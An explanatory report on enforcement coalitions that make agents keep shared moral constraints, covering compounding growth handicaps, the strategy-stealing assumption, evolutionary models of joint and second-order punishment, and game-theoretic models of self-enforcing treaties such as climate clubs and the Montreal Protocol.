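# Coalitions that enforce shared moral constraints on all competitors

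## Why moral constraints can cost their holders, and three proposed remedies

Many moral codes outright forbid acts such as deceiving people, enslaving them, or attacking them without provocation. An agent that obeys such a code, whether a person, a firm, a state or an artificial system, gives up whatever it could have gained by those acts. If the acts are advantageous, competitors willing to commit them gain wealth and power faster, and over a long enough contest they may end up with most of both.

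One proposed remedy is an enforcement coalition, a group of agents that all follow the constraint and act together to make violating it unprofitable or impossible for everyone, including agents that never accepted it. The coalition might punish violators jointly, bind them by treaty, or support a single enforcer too strong to resist. Philosophers and AI researchers have mostly discussed the problem in relation to the very long-run future, but much of the relevant evidence comes from older and smaller cases.

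### Side constraints and the competitive handicap

A side constraint is a rule against doing certain acts that holds even when breaking it would bring about more good, or fewer violations by others. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates it with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. The constraint forbids A to kill B, even though three people will die instead of one. An agent that only wanted as few killings as possible would kill B.

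In a contest, an agent that merely dislikes lying can tell one lie today to keep a habitual liar out of power tomorrow, while an agent constrained never to lie can't do so no matter how much good the lie would do.

An actor's competitive handicap is the growth, wealth or power it gives up, relative to its rivals, by keeping a moral constraint. Some constraints may impose no handicap. A trader known for honesty can win customers that a cheat loses, and a state that never attacks may find allies more easily. Whether a given constraint handicaps its holder is an empirical question and depends partly on the rival, since a competitor with bad aims but the same scruples gains no advantage from the constraint.

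Where a handicap does exist, though, even a small one compounds. Suppose constrained agents grow by 2 per cent a year and violators by 3 per cent. If the constrained agents start with a share s of all resources, then after t years they hold

s / (s + (1 − s) × r^t), where r = 1.03 / 1.02 ≈ 1.0098.

| Years | Constrained share, starting at 50% | Constrained share, starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 97.4% |
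| 500 | 0.8% | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

Even if the constrained agents start with 99 per cent of all holdings, their rivals catch up after about 471 years. The constrained agents' own holdings still grow at 2 per cent a year, or roughly twenty-thousandfold in five centuries, so their shrinking share might not matter to them if they only wanted a comfortable life. It matters if the rivals can turn a larger share into military force, or if both sides are competing for something fixed in supply, such as land.

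The arithmetic also assumes that the constraint lowers its holder's growth rate rather than causing a one-off loss. If an agent gives up a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share of the total drops from 50 per cent to 47.4 per cent and stays there. The table is an illustration of compounding, not a forecast, since no real growth rate has held steady for a thousand years.

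### The strategy-stealing assumption

There is a well-known argument that good agents need not lose ground at all. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a future in which people compete with AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is roughly power that its holder can later use for any end. For example, if the AI system builds factories or buys land, the humans can do the same. If the assumption holds, each side keeps about the share of influence it started with, and the two differ only in what they finally use it for.

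Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* provides the mathematical support. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total. Taylor also assumes the game is symmetric, meaning that swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs. If a coalition has three quarters of the players and the remaining quarter oppose it, the coalition can split into three groups, each the size of the opposing group, and have each one independently copy the opponents' policy. By symmetry, all four groups then expect the same share, so the coalition expects three quarters of the total. More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

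The guarantee is of no use to minority coalitions. A coalition of between a half and two thirds of the players is guaranteed only a half, and a commenter on Taylor's post reported games in which a coalition just short of two thirds can get no more than that. The coalition must also know what its opponents are doing in enough detail to copy it. Taylor conceded that in the real world a good move for one agent depends on its location and circumstances, so it isn't obvious what copying would involve.

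A side constraint breaks a more basic condition of the proof, the symmetry that gives every player the same available actions. If the opponents' best policy involves lying to third parties or striking first, a coalition that refuses to do so cannot use that policy, and the step where all the groups play alike fails. The coalition may hold a large majority and still lose share. It might find a strategy within its constraints that does equally well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

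Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, suggested that the assumption made more sense as a goal to work towards than as a description of the world. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise one could adopt for the sake of argument, and agreed that the goal of making it true deserved a better name. Christiano also thought that people who care less than their rivals about the distant future might give those rivals a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answered that conceding a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of what the future might have contained.

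### Competition that everyone would like to end, and competition that someone prefers

In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people tend to conflate when discussing competition and goodness. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. His examples are arms races and a race to colonise space in which each party wastes huge resources trying to get there first. The other is failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, which means that agents with good values are at a disadvantage even if nobody is wasting anything by their own standards. His most extreme case is an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. He called such agents "locusts", then said he regretted the name and proposed "power maximiser".

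A small model shows why the difference matters. Two powers hold 50 units of resources each, and another 100 are unclaimed. Each power burns some of its own holdings in the race, and the unclaimed units are divided in proportion to the amounts burned (economists call this a Tullock contest). If both powers want resources to use afterwards, each does best by burning 25. They then split the unclaimed units evenly and finish with 75 each. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the unclaimed units evenly, each would have 100. Both want that agreement, but each needs a credible assurance that the other won't break out of it early. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that they can reach such agreements, partly because better technology may make commitments easier to give and to check, and partly because no party wants the waste.

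If one of the two is instead a power maximiser, which puts no value on anything it leaves unburned, it burns all 50 of its units. The other's best reply is to burn about 21, which wins it 29 units of the prize and leaves it with 59 in total. The power maximiser has no reason to accept an offer to call off the race and split the prize evenly, because it would get 50 units of new territory instead of the 71 it gets by fighting, and it doesn't value the units it would save.

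Some deals may still be possible. The weaker party could concede the 71 units in advance, burn nothing, and finish with 79 instead of 59. That would spare it the waste, but the division of new territory would be exactly as unequal as before, because what each side can demand in a bargain depends on what it would get without one. A rival that values the burning itself would refuse even this deal. Carlsmith concludes that agreement addresses the waste but not the conflict of values.

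How bad the conflict would get is uncertain. If whoever reaches a resource first can defend it easily, slower growers could keep much of what they have. People sometimes tell Carlsmith with great confidence that war in space would favour the defender, but he is less sure.

Most violators are presumably not power maximisers. They lie or attack because they gain from it, and would be content with a world in which nobody did. Carlsmith nonetheless lists moral constraints among the ways strategy stealing can fail, and even an ordinary opportunist can exploit them. Suppose two traders earn 3 each when both are honest and 2 each when both lie, while a liar facing an honest partner earns 5 and leaves the partner 1. Two opportunists could agree to be honest and enforce the agreement by threatening to lie in return. An agent with a side constraint against lying cannot make that threat. It will be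 honest whatever happens, so its partner can lie without being lied to in return, and earn 5 instead of 3. To change the partner's mind, the constrained agent needs some other form of pressure, such as withdrawing trade.

### What each remedy would have to achieve

Joint punishment supplies such a lever. In the trading example, lying brings an extra 2, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. If the coalition catches only half of all lies, each penalty has to exceed 4. Members must punish by means their own constraint allows, so they cannot answer fraud with fraud. (Whether side constraints permit coercing others at all is a separate dispute in moral philosophy.) Punishing must also not slow the members' own growth too much. If sanctions cut the violators' growth from 3 per cent to 2 but cut the members' growth by half a percentage point, the members still fall behind, though half as fast.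 Every member gains when violators stop, whether or not it helped punish them, so members are tempted to keep the constraint themselves but leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding.

A treaty replaces some of that coercion with consent. Each party must expect to gain more by signing than by staying out, and must believe that the others will comply. The parties therefore need ways to verify compliance and to respond to a breach quickly enough to matter. Constrained agents usually have to offer something besides their restraint, since the other side already benefits from it without giving anything in return. They might offer market access, or a limit on weapons that their own morality would have let them build. They may have nothing that a committed power maximiser wants except more power.

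A dominant enforcer is one agent strong enough to impose the constraint without the consent of those it binds. It is the only one of the three arrangements that could, in theory, bind rivals who prefer the competition. The enforcer would have to gain a large enough lead, keep it, and obey the constraint itself when nobody could punish it for doing otherwise. It would also have to act early. At the growth rates used above, violators who start with 1 per cent of resources need about 246 years to reach 10 per cent, but only another 225 to reach half. At the extreme, the enforcer becomes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

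Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this kind of restriction, at least against power maximisers, and he finds the prospect frightening. People have considered banning the creation of agents with such values and enforcing limits on reproduction, space settlement, technical progress and military build-up. A body able to impose all that could bring tyranny or stagnation, and it might fix one set of values permanently, which is known as value lock-in.

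In practice the remedies overlap. Treaties often authorise sanctions, and a coalition that punishes successfully for long enough may come to look like a dominant enforcer.

### Members and outsiders

An enforcement coalition has to deal with both members and outsiders, and what works on one group may have no effect on the other. Members accept the constraint but are tempted to break it quietly or to let others do the punishing. Because they would still rather live under the rule than without it, and they value their standing in the group, modest penalties and the threat of expulsion have some effect on them. Outsiders never shared the constraint and can't be expelled from a group they didn't join. The coalition has to take away what they gain by violating the constraint or physically prevent the violation, and they may be growing faster than the coalition.

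The line between members and outsiders can shift. A member's successors may not share its values, and an outsider that depends on trade with the coalition may behave much like a member for decades. Still, evidence that a group can discipline its own shirkers is weak evidence that it can restrain a rival that wants the group gone, and it is easy to mistake the first ability for the second.

The available evidence is of very different kinds. Mathematical models can show when enforcement would be stable, given assumptions about payoffs that may not hold anywhere. Laboratory experiments show how people, and lately language models, behave when they can pay to punish one another, usually for small stakes. Field studies of shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems involve real livelihoods, but mainly among neighbours who depend on the same resource. The history of arms control covers hostile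 states, and a few episodes, such as Britain's campaign against the slave trade, show a strong power imposing a moral rule on unwilling rivals. The rest is philosophical argument. The problem is hardest for agents far more capable than any state, which might be able to copy themselves or choose their successors' values, and nobody has observed such agents. Even the longest historical cases also last only decades or a few centuries, while a minority growing one percentage point a year faster than its rivals would need nearly five hundred years to overcome a 99 per cent majority.

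## Mathematical models of joint punishment

The deterrence condition from the trading example, that the expected penalty must outweigh the gain from a violation, can require very large penalties. If a lie earns 5 units and the coalition detects a quarter of all lies, the penalty must be more than 20 to make lying worse than honesty. A liar who owns only 15 units cannot lose that much, so the coalition would have to detect more than a third of its lies before taking everything could deter it. In theory, a rare, heavy penalty works as well as a frequent, light one, but in the behavioural experiments of *The cost of noise*, punishment applied only some of the time failed to sustain cooperation.

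Deterrence can work on a power maximiser even if nobody can persuade it that restraint is good. If breaking a rule adds one percentage point to its yearly growth and the resulting penalties subtract two, it grows faster by obeying, so it should obey if it cares only about growth. That makes it easier to deter than a fanatic who would attack whatever the consequences. But it will go back to breaking the rule as soon as that makes it grow faster, so the coalition has to be able to keep up the penalties indefinitely. The coalition's ability to do this depends largely on how much it owns compared with the violators.

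### What punishment costs a coalition of a given size

The model below is this report's illustration, not a published result. A coalition holds a share s of all resources and violators hold the rest. Without punishment, the violators' yearly growth exceeds the coalition's by d, the competitive handicap. Each year the coalition spends a fraction k of its resources on punishment, and each unit it spends destroys e units of the violators' resources.

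Spending k lowers the coalition's own growth by k. The violators lose e × k × s out of the 1 − s they hold, so their growth falls by e × k × s/(1 − s). The two sides grow equally fast when

k = d / (e × s/(1 − s) − 1).

This has a positive solution only if s is greater than 1/(1 + e). With a handicap of 1 per cent, the coalition has to spend the following fraction of its resources every year just to hold its share:

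| Coalition's share | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.09% |
| 60% | impossible | 2.0% | 0.29% |
| 50% | impossible | impossible | 0.5% |

If a unit of punishment destroys exactly one unit of the violators' resources (e = 1), a coalition with half of all resources can't hold its share however much it spends, because it loses a unit for every unit it destroys. Better methods of punishment lower the share a coalition needs, to just over a quarter at e = 3. Poor detection raises it. If half of what the coalition spends goes on looking for violators it never finds, e falls from 1 to 0.5, and a coalition with 80 per cent of all resources must spend three times as much each year.

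The longer a coalition delays punishment, the more it must spend to hold its share of resources. At the growth rates used earlier, 2 per cent for constrained agents and 3 per cent for violators, a coalition that does nothing falls from 80 per cent of resources to 60 in about a century. The spending needed to hold its share rises sixfold in that time, and about 42 years later no amount is enough. A coalition that spends more than it needs to early on can spend less later. If it has 80 per cent and spends 1 per cent a year instead of the 0.33 it needs, it reaches 90 per cent in a little over twenty years, and can then hold its position by spending 0.13 per cent a year.

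When the coalition's share is below 2/(2 + e), which is two thirds if e = 1, punishment costs it more than the handicap it is trying to remove. At 60 per cent, it would have to spend 2 per cent a year to cancel a handicap of 1 per cent. Both its growth and the violators' would then be zero. A coalition that cared only about its own living standards should stop punishing well before that point. It would continue only if it had reason to fear what the violators would do with a larger share.

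The threshold also affects which power maximisers the coalition can deter. Suppose each side holds half, e is 1, and the coalition threatens to spend 2 per cent a year on punishment. An agent that ignores the threat grows at 1 per cent, while one that obeys grows at 2. An agent that cares only about its own holdings therefore obeys, but one that wants to be large relative to everyone else may accept the losses, because the coalition would not grow at all while punishing it. Above the threshold, a coalition that spends enough can deter both kinds of agent. Below it, the coalition can deter only the first kind, and only if it is willing to carry out a threat that reduces its own share.

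In the model, violators never retaliate, which gives the coalition an important advantage. The model also treats the coalition as a single agent with a single budget.

### Members who leave the punishing to others

A member that keeps the constraint but contributes nothing to punishment (a shirker) grows at 2 per cent, while a contributor grows at 2 per cent minus k. If the coalition holds 80 per cent of resources and e = 1, a shirker takes about 210 years to double its size relative to a contributor. At 60 per cent, it takes 35 years. This second-order free riding also raises the burden on the remaining contributors more than proportionally. If members holding half of the 80 per cent coalition's resources stop contributing, the rest hold 40 per cent against the violators' 20, and each must spend 1 per cent instead of 0.33 to keep pace with the violators. Contributors and violators then both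 grow at 1 per cent, while shirkers grow at 2 per cent.

A member that doesn't contribute to joint punishment would outgrow the others whether its reason was selfishness, pacifism or forgetfulness. So evolutionary models are useful here even though they were mostly written with self-interested individuals in mind.

Most of these models use the public goods game, in which each player decides whether to pay an amount c into a common pool. The pool is multiplied and shared out, so that the group does best if everyone pays, but each player does better by keeping the money. A peer punisher pays in and then fines every defector (non-payer) in its group. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), each fine costs the defector β and the punisher a smaller amount γ. Strategies with higher payoffs spread by imitation or reproduction. A player who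 contributes without punishing saves γ per defector, and so earns more than a punisher whenever the group contains defectors.

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) describes how punishers tend to eliminate defectors but also die out themselves because punishing lowers their payoffs. The remaining contributors then have no defence when defectors reappear. Punishment can sometimes benefit punishers overall, if they gain more from the cooperation it induces than they lose by punishing. Even then, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishment cannot rise above a modest frequency.

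A contributor gives up the same amount however many others contribute, but a punisher gives up less as defectors become rare. In models like the one in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), a modest advantage for groups with many punishers can therefore make up for what punishers lose within their groups. This requires many competing groups. A coalition that intends to bind the whole world has few or no rivals, so it needs another way to get its members to bear the burden of punishing.

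### Punishing those who do not punish

The obvious remedy is to punish the shirkers too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested it in 1986 in a computer simulation of 20 agents. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) later rebuilt the simulation. Each agent in turn can defect, which gains it 3 points and makes each of the others lose 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, losing 2 points and making the defector lose 9. Agents differ in boldness (how readily they defect) and vengefulness (how readily they punish), and the more successful ones leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Axelrod concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse in this setting, because agents lost points by punishing.

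He then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. Punishing a bystander lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the bystander's by 9, the same amounts as for punishing a defector. The norm against defecting became established in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once agents become timid, they defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see it. A bystander who sees a defection and doesn't punish it is also unlikely to be noticed, so forgiving agents do slightly better than vengeful ones. Vengefulness declines, and eventually bold agents do better again.

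The result was also sensitive to Axelrod's payoffs. An agent could lose at most 171 in a round for defecting but up to 3,078 for failing to punish, which is hard to reconcile with how people treat, for example, a colleague who doesn't complain about a latecomer. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the cost and severity of metapunishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because agents kept defecting and each defection exposed the bystanders who failed to punish it. By the same mechanism, a coalition whose rules are rarely broken might lose the habit of enforcing them.

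*The evolution of metanorms*, a 2009 replication by Michael Prietula and Daniel Conway, generally supports Axelrod but contradicts his conjecture that metanorms work only if readiness to punish defectors is linked to readiness to punish bystanders. Galan and Izquierdo had thought the norm unlikely to last without that link. However, when Prietula and Conway gave groups unequal power, metanorms failed without a more elaborate system of sanctions. This suggests that coalitions whose members differ greatly in strength may have trouble enforcing their norms.

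*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) models "moralistic" strategies, whose followers cooperate and punish anyone who fails to cooperate or to punish. If the penalties are large enough, a population of moralists is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare individual who behaves differently does worse than the rest.

Boyd and Richerson showed that moralistic punishment can stabilise any individually costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. In a simplified case, each member of a group of 20 moralists can take 1 unit from anyone who breaks a rule or declines to punish a rule-breaker. An offender loses 19 units to the other members, so everyone does better to obey as long as obeying costs less than 19, whatever the rule does for the group. A ban on deceiving people is stable in such a group, as is a duty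 to deceive foreigners or a requirement to burn 10 units a year in a ceremony that benefits nobody.

Moralistic punishment can hold together a league of violators as well as a coalition of constrained agents, and the mathematics does not favour the better rule. The rule a group ends up with depends on which one it starts with and on how the first punishers become established.

### Waiting for a quorum

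A lone punisher in a group of defectors lowers its own payoff by punishing each of them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, model punishers who limit this loss by coordinating first. Individuals meet in groups of 18, and those willing to punish send a signal that reduces their own payoff. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal.

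The other new assumption is that each punisher loses less when more people punish together. In the main version, each punisher's loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number taking part. Someone who punishes a free-rider alone loses 1.5 times as much as a person loses by cooperating, whereas four people punishing together each lose about 0.09 times that amount.

If groups form at random, a few punishers still cannot spread, because they are usually alone and have signalled for nothing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also modelled groups whose members resemble one another slightly more than chance would predict, using a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers who acted only in groups of at least two, three or four could then spread from very small numbers if cooperation produced four times what the cooperator gave up, but not if it produced only twice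 that amount. Where four punishers out of 18 were enough to act, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains available with higher quorums.

Second-order free riders persist in this model but don't take over. A punisher does better than a free rider only in a group with exactly as many punishers as the quorum requires, because if it stopped punishing, the others would stop too and cooperation would end. In groups with more punishers than that, free riders do better. As free riders multiply, more groups have exactly the number of punishers they need, and punishing becomes worthwhile again, so the population settles at a stable mixture of the two. For this to work, signaling an intention to punish must be burdensome enough to deter those who would signal and then not punish.

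A quorum rule suits constrained agents, who could declare themselves ready to punish while risking little until enough others have done the same. The assumption that punishers risk less harm as their numbers grow is more doubtful. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify it by noting that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of its punishers, which is reasonable for one free-rider among 18 foragers but much less so for a rival that owns a third of the world's resources. Without this assumption, punishers have to be far more common before punishment is stable. The model's free-riders are also unusually compliant, since they cooperate once punished.

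### Paying in advance

When everyone keeps the rule, there is nobody to punish, so the group cannot identify and punish members who would never punish a violator. Such members can become more common by chance alone, and there may be too few punishers left by the time someone breaks the rule.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by having each punisher pay a fixed sum into a punishment fund before the game begins, roughly like paying towards a police force. Anyone who doesn't pay is visible at once, even if there are no violators. The deterrence condition is therefore easier to meet for missed payments than for lies. If the coalition detects only a quarter of lies, it needs a penalty four times the gain from lying, but it can detect nearly every missed payment, so the fine for missing one need only slightly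 exceed the payment.

In the main simulations, players meet in groups of five drawn from a population of 100. Each may contribute 1 unit, which is tripled and shared among the other four. A payment into the punishment fund is 0.7 units. Players may instead stay out of the game and earn 1 unit. They copy whoever earns more and occasionally try a strategy at random.

If the fund fines only those who don't contribute to the common pool, fund-payers make up only one seventh of the population in the long run, while contributors who don't pay into the fund, defectors and non-participants each make up two sevenths. If the fund also fines people who contribute but don't pay into it (second-order punishment), fund-payers take over the whole population. Ordinary peer punishers, who pay only when there is someone to punish, make up about 94 per cent of the population with or without second-order punishment,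 although cooperation sometimes breaks down and has to start again. When both kinds of punisher compete, fund-payers win if second-order punishment is in force and peer punishers win if it isn't.

The fund is stable, but it leaves players with less when everyone contributes and nobody needs punishing. Each player then earns 1.3 with the fund and 2 under peer punishment, because the fund costs the same whether or not there is anyone to punish. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) makes the same general point about laboratory games, where higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off after subtracting the cost of punishment.

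A more serious limitation is that neither kind of punishment emerges unless players can stay out of the game. If participation is compulsory, only free-riders remain in the long run. Boyd and Mathew, in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, explain why opting out matters in an earlier model of the same type. When everyone defects, players who opt out do better than the defectors, so they multiply. This makes defectors less common and gives punishers a chance to spread.

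Opting out makes sense for a fishery or a trading association, but much less sense for a rule against aggression, since an aggressor can attack those who stay out as easily as those who join. Constrained agents have one advantage over the players in these models, because they already keep the rule on principle and only have to work out how to fund punishment. Sigmund and colleagues also leave open how anyone sets up the fund and who restrains the people running it.

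Recent modelling work has mostly focused on conditions that make the problem milder. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025), payoffs depend on the current state of the population, and this feedback strengthens cooperation whatever the size of the fine or the cost of imposing it. Second-order free riding also becomes less severe, but only partly and only under certain conditions. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* explores a similar idea in finite populations by letting the return on contributions depend on how common each strategy is. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) addresses the cost of punishment in games where players interact mainly with their neighbours.

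The share-and-cost model has its own feedback, since a larger share lowers the cost of punishment. This does little to prevent shirking, because low costs make shirkers easier to tolerate, but shirkers still grow faster than the members that bear the costs.

### Punishment in the hands of violators

In nearly all of these models, only cooperators can punish. Violators can cheat and be punished for it, but they cannot retaliate or fine someone for being honest. Real violators can do both, and theorists call the punishment of cooperators antisocial punishment.

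In 2011 David Rand and Martin Nowak dropped the restriction and let every type of player punish every other type. According to the summary in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and natural selection favoured substantial levels of antisocial punishment. Quorums also seem vulnerable to antisocial punishment. The title of a 2014 book chapter listed among Rand's publications, *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, is a direct reply to Boyd, Gintis and Bowles.

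Other results are less discouraging. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, models the punishment fund as a public resource. In that model, people who contribute to punishing defectors can become established without kinship, an exit option or the other usual supports for cooperation. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allow every possible strategy in a public goods game, including the perverse ones that most modellers exclude. Coordinated punishment of defectors can still emerge, although antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long it lasts. If individuals can't see which punishing institution they face and adjust their behaviour to it, violators who coordinate their own punishment can undermine cooperation.

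## Mathematical models of treaties and ruling coalitions

Joint punishment works on agents that cannot escape it, but sovereign states can refuse to join an agreement or leave it later, and no court can force them back. Economists call a treaty between such agents self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). External stability determines the size at which an agreement stops growing.

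### Why voluntary agreements stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two models of self-enforcing environmental treaties, one in which countries decide whether to sign and one in which they interact repeatedly. He concluded from both that such treaties can achieve little.

An example from Barrett, reproduced by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), shows why. Ten identical countries can each reduce a shared pollutant. Each unit of reduction is worth 10 to every country, and q units cost the country that makes them q²/8. A country acting alone stops at 40 units, where the cost of one more unit reaches the 10 it would gain. If k countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint benefit, each signatory makes 40 × k units of reduction. Each country earns 3,800 without a treaty and 20,000 if all ten sign.

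| Members already in | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins | Penalty needed to make it join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 0 |
| 3 | 6,200 | 5,600 | 600 |
| 5 | 11,800 | 8,800 | 3,000 |
| 7 | 20,600 | 13,600 | 7,000 |
| 8 | 26,200 | 16,600 | 9,600 |
| 9 | 32,600 | 20,000 | 12,600 |

The treaty stops at three members because a fourth would lose 600 by joining. Total benefits are then 57,200, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation, so the treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

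A member's only incentive to stay is that the others will do less if it leaves. A country that leaves a treaty of three saves 1,600 in costs but loses 1,600 in benefits because everyone does less, so it gains nothing. A country that leaves a treaty of ten saves 19,800 and loses only 7,200, so it is better off leaving.

Constrained agents can't threaten to drop the constraint, as in the trading example, but they can threaten to spend less on enforcement. If ten agents all keep the constraint, and each unit that one of them spends on restraining violators benefits all ten, they are in the same position as the ten countries. With the payoffs above, three of them would invest seriously in enforcement and the other seven would mostly leave it to those three, which is again second-order free riding.

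Countries that deal with each other for decades could in theory sustain almost any cooperation, if they are patient, by threatening never to cooperate again after a breach. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, doubts that anyone would believe this threat, because the remaining countries would all be better off if they forgave the offender and started again. He therefore adds the condition that the countries called on to punish must not prefer, as a group, to call the punishment off.

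In his simplest model, cooperating costs a country c. Each cooperating country brings a benefit of d to every country that cooperates and b to every country that doesn't. While N − 1 countries punish an offender by withholding cooperation, and the offender cooperates to make amends, each punisher earns b. If they forgive it, each earns dN − c. The threat is believable only if b is at least as large as dN − c, so full cooperation can last only if

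N ≤ (b + c) / d.

If b and d are 1 and c is 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 from it. If b and d are 3 and c is 4, each of 150 countries would gain 446 from full cooperation, but no more than two countries can sustain it. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the second case because it is more valuable, so the punishers give up more by suspending it.

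Other economists think this pessimism depends too much on the payoffs Barrett chose. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, give an example in which the amount of cooperation does not steadily fall as cooperation becomes more valuable. In their own model, countries can abandon an agreement at any time and negotiate another. Small agreements form and collapse, partly because each member hopes to free-ride on the next one, and eventually a large one may form and last. For that to happen, the countries must believe that success is possible but difficult. If they were sure that another large agreement would soon follow, they would leave the one they had.

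Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find a trade-off between lasting agreements that require a lot from few members and short-lived ones that require little from many. A coalition against deception might likewise get many more signatures for a ban on the worst frauds than for a ban on all lying.

### Penalties on outsiders

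The last column of the table suggests a remedy. Suppose that each member's sanctions cost every outsider 1,000. Seven members then impose 7,000, which is just enough to bring in an eighth. Eight members impose 8,000, which is too little to bring in a ninth. At 1,400 per member, all ten countries join. (This leaves out what the sanctions cost the members that impose them.)

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members reduce emissions and charge tariffs on imports from non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he found that without sanctions the only stable coalitions reduce emissions very little, whereas small trade penalties can produce a large coalition that reduces them a lot. Because a small tariff brings in revenue for the country that charges it, it is a more believable threat than abandoning the treaty's purpose. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, a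 version of the argument for general readers published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nordhaus blames free riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Barrett had pointed out soon after the treaty was negotiated that it had no mechanism to deter countries from staying out. Karp and Sakamoto are less convinced that sanctions are necessary, and note that Nordhaus used one of the simplest models available.

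The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. It could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. Nearly every country eventually joined, and Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders.

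A five-country game from Barrett helps explain what a threshold adds. Each country that cooperates gives up 4 and adds 3 to the payoff of every country, including its own. Without a threshold, two countries sign and get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. If all five signed, each would get 11. But once an agreement has two members, any other country that joins ends up 1 worse off than if it had stayed out.

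Now suppose that each member's trade restrictions reduce every outsider's payoff by 0.3. Two members impose a loss of 0.6 and three impose 0.9, neither of which is enough to make another country join. Four members impose 1.2, which is enough to make the fifth join. A treaty that starts with two members therefore stays at two, while one that takes effect only when four have signed ends up with all five. The threshold protects early signatories from bearing the treaty's burden in a group too small for its sanctions to bring in anyone else.

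Montreal was a favourable case, though. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning these chemicals were so large, relative to the cost, that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The remaining problems were to make the ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. A rule against conquest would be much harder to spread this way, because the violator may grow by conquest. It may also trade little with the coalition, so losing access to the coalition's markets would do it little harm.

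### Patience and hard bargaining

Agents have to agree on a treaty before they can enforce it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon models bargaining and enforcement as successive phases of one game. He argues that there are nearly always many possible treaties that both sides would prefer to none, but that the two sides rank these treaties differently. Each side may hold out for its favourite, and neither knows for certain the least that the other would accept.

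When states care more about the future, the second phase becomes easier and the first becomes harder. Suppose a treaty is worth 1 a year to a state on its rival's terms and 2 a year on its own preferred terms. If the state cheats, it gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. If it values each year's payoff at 75 per cent of the previous year's, the treaty on its rival's terms is worth 4 in total, so it would sign and then cheat. At 90 per cent, the same treaty is worth 10, so it complies. At 99 per cent, the treaty is worth 100, and the state has little reason to cheat.

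But if the state holds out for another year before accepting the worse terms, it loses only 1, and it may win an extra 1 every year from then on. At 90 per cent, holding out is worthwhile if the rival has more than about an 11 per cent chance of giving way. At 99 per cent, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. If both sides reason like this, they may go without a treaty for a long time. Fearon thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories concerned only with cheating.

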